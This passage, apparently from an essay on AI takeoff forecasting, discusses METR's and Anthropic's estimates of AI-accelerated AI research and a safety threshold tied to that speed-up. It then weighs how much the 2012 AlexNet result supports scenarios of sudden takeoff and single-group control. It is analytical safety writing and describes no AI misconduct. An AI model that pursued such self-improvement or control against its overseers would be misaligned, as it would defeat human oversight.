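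More computing power is an obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not account for it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and real research includes many tasks that are harder to check. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from examining the reasoning properly.

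Anthropic's own statements changed over the same period. One threshold in its safety policy is crossed when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

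On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. According to a document from the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Anthropic's announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and METR's assessment is better evidence of what has already happened.

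These figures bear on takeoff more directly than AlexNet does because they concern *A*, the quantity that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about. In 2012, *A* was practically zero. By late 2026, it seems large and seems to have grown in stages, which fits Christiano's expectation that mediocre self-improvement comes first. Yudkowsky could answer that the threshold is still ahead and that models just below it would look useful anyway.

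A doubling in the pace of research does not show that the feedback loop will keep accelerating. Research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, even if *r* is below 1 and progress would slow down once AI did all of it. Estimating *r* would take a series of measurements of how much further improvement each increase in research effort produced. METR has published a single comparison, between two periods at one company.

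People can also change the pace. In September, while METR was still collecting its data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. But a pause in releases doesn't necessarily slow the loop, because a company can keep using its unreleased models for research.

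### Four premises

The case for a sudden takeoff that leaves one group in control combines several claims, and AlexNet is evidence about only some of them.

| Premise | Can the events of 2012 test it? |
|---|---|
| A new idea can make AI much better all at once | Yes, though only as one case in a small field |
| The systems just before the breakthrough may have little effect | Partly: earlier networks changed few researchers' minds, but the contest did not measure economic or military effects |
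| The group that makes the breakthrough keeps its lead | Partly: rivals caught up within about a year, but the team had published its method |
| AI that improves AI sets off explosive progress | No, because AlexNet did no research |

Forecasters rely on different premises. Byrnes's scenario requires a jump and forerunners that hardly matter, but not self-improvement. Shulman's requires feedback from self-improvement, but not a jump. Yudkowsky's original picture draws on all four premises. Learning about AlexNet is therefore some reason to take Byrnes's scenario more seriously, but hardly any reason to reconsider Shulman's.

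### How far should one case move anyone?

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much the 2012 result should change someone's view. Consider only the premise that new ideas can bring jumps, and call the two sides the "jumps" view and the "smooth" view. Suppose someone thinks the smooth view is three times as likely, so the odds on jumps are 1 to 3, or 25%. Suppose also that an episode like AlexNet is twice as likely if the jumps view is true. Multiplying the odds by two gives 2 to 3, or 40%.

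The factor of two is only an illustration, and it would be right only if someone had picked image recognition before knowing what happened there. But people discuss 2012 because it was dramatic. If they had searched many parts of AI for the most striking episode, they would probably have found a dramatic one whether the fast or the slow view of takeoff is correct.

Suppose an area of AI has a 20% chance of producing such an episode on the jumps view and a 10% chance on the smooth view. The table shows how strongly finding at least one episode favors the jumps view, given the number of areas people searched and assuming the areas are independent.

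| Areas searched | Chance of finding one, jumps view | Chance of finding one, smooth view | Factor | Updated probability of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 1.6 | 35% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 1.4 | 31% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 1.1 | 27% |

When people can pick an example from twenty areas, a striking one raises the probability only from 25% to 27%. Nobody knows how many episodes people implicitly passed over before choosing AlexNet, but AI had many benchmarks and subfields, so ten or twenty seems more realistic than one.

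Counting all the cases is much more informative than picking the best one, because AlexNet can support either view depending on what happened in other areas. If exactly four of the twenty areas had produced a jump, the evidence would favour the jumps view by 2.4 to 1, but if AlexNet were the only jump, the evidence would favour the smooth view by almost 5 to 1.

The factor also depends on how likely a jump is under the smooth view. Christiano expects smooth progress mainly in crowded fields, and only six teams entered the 2012 contest. If a jump in such a small field had a 15% chance under his view instead of 10%, the factor would be only 1.3, even without any hindsight.

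An update on jumps also changes the probability of a takeoff scenario by less when the scenario has other requirements. Suppose that, in a scenario like Byrnes's, one group's control depends on a jump, forerunners with little effect and a lasting lead. Someone who gives each of the last two an even chance, independently of everything else, would raise the probability of all three from about 6% to 10% after the full update on jumps, or to 8% after allowing for a search through ten areas. AlexNet's short lead would reduce both updated figures, because it lowers the chance that leads last. The 2012 result doesn't change the probability of explosive feedback, because a program that could only label photographs would have done equally well in the contest whether or not self-improving AI leads to an explosion.
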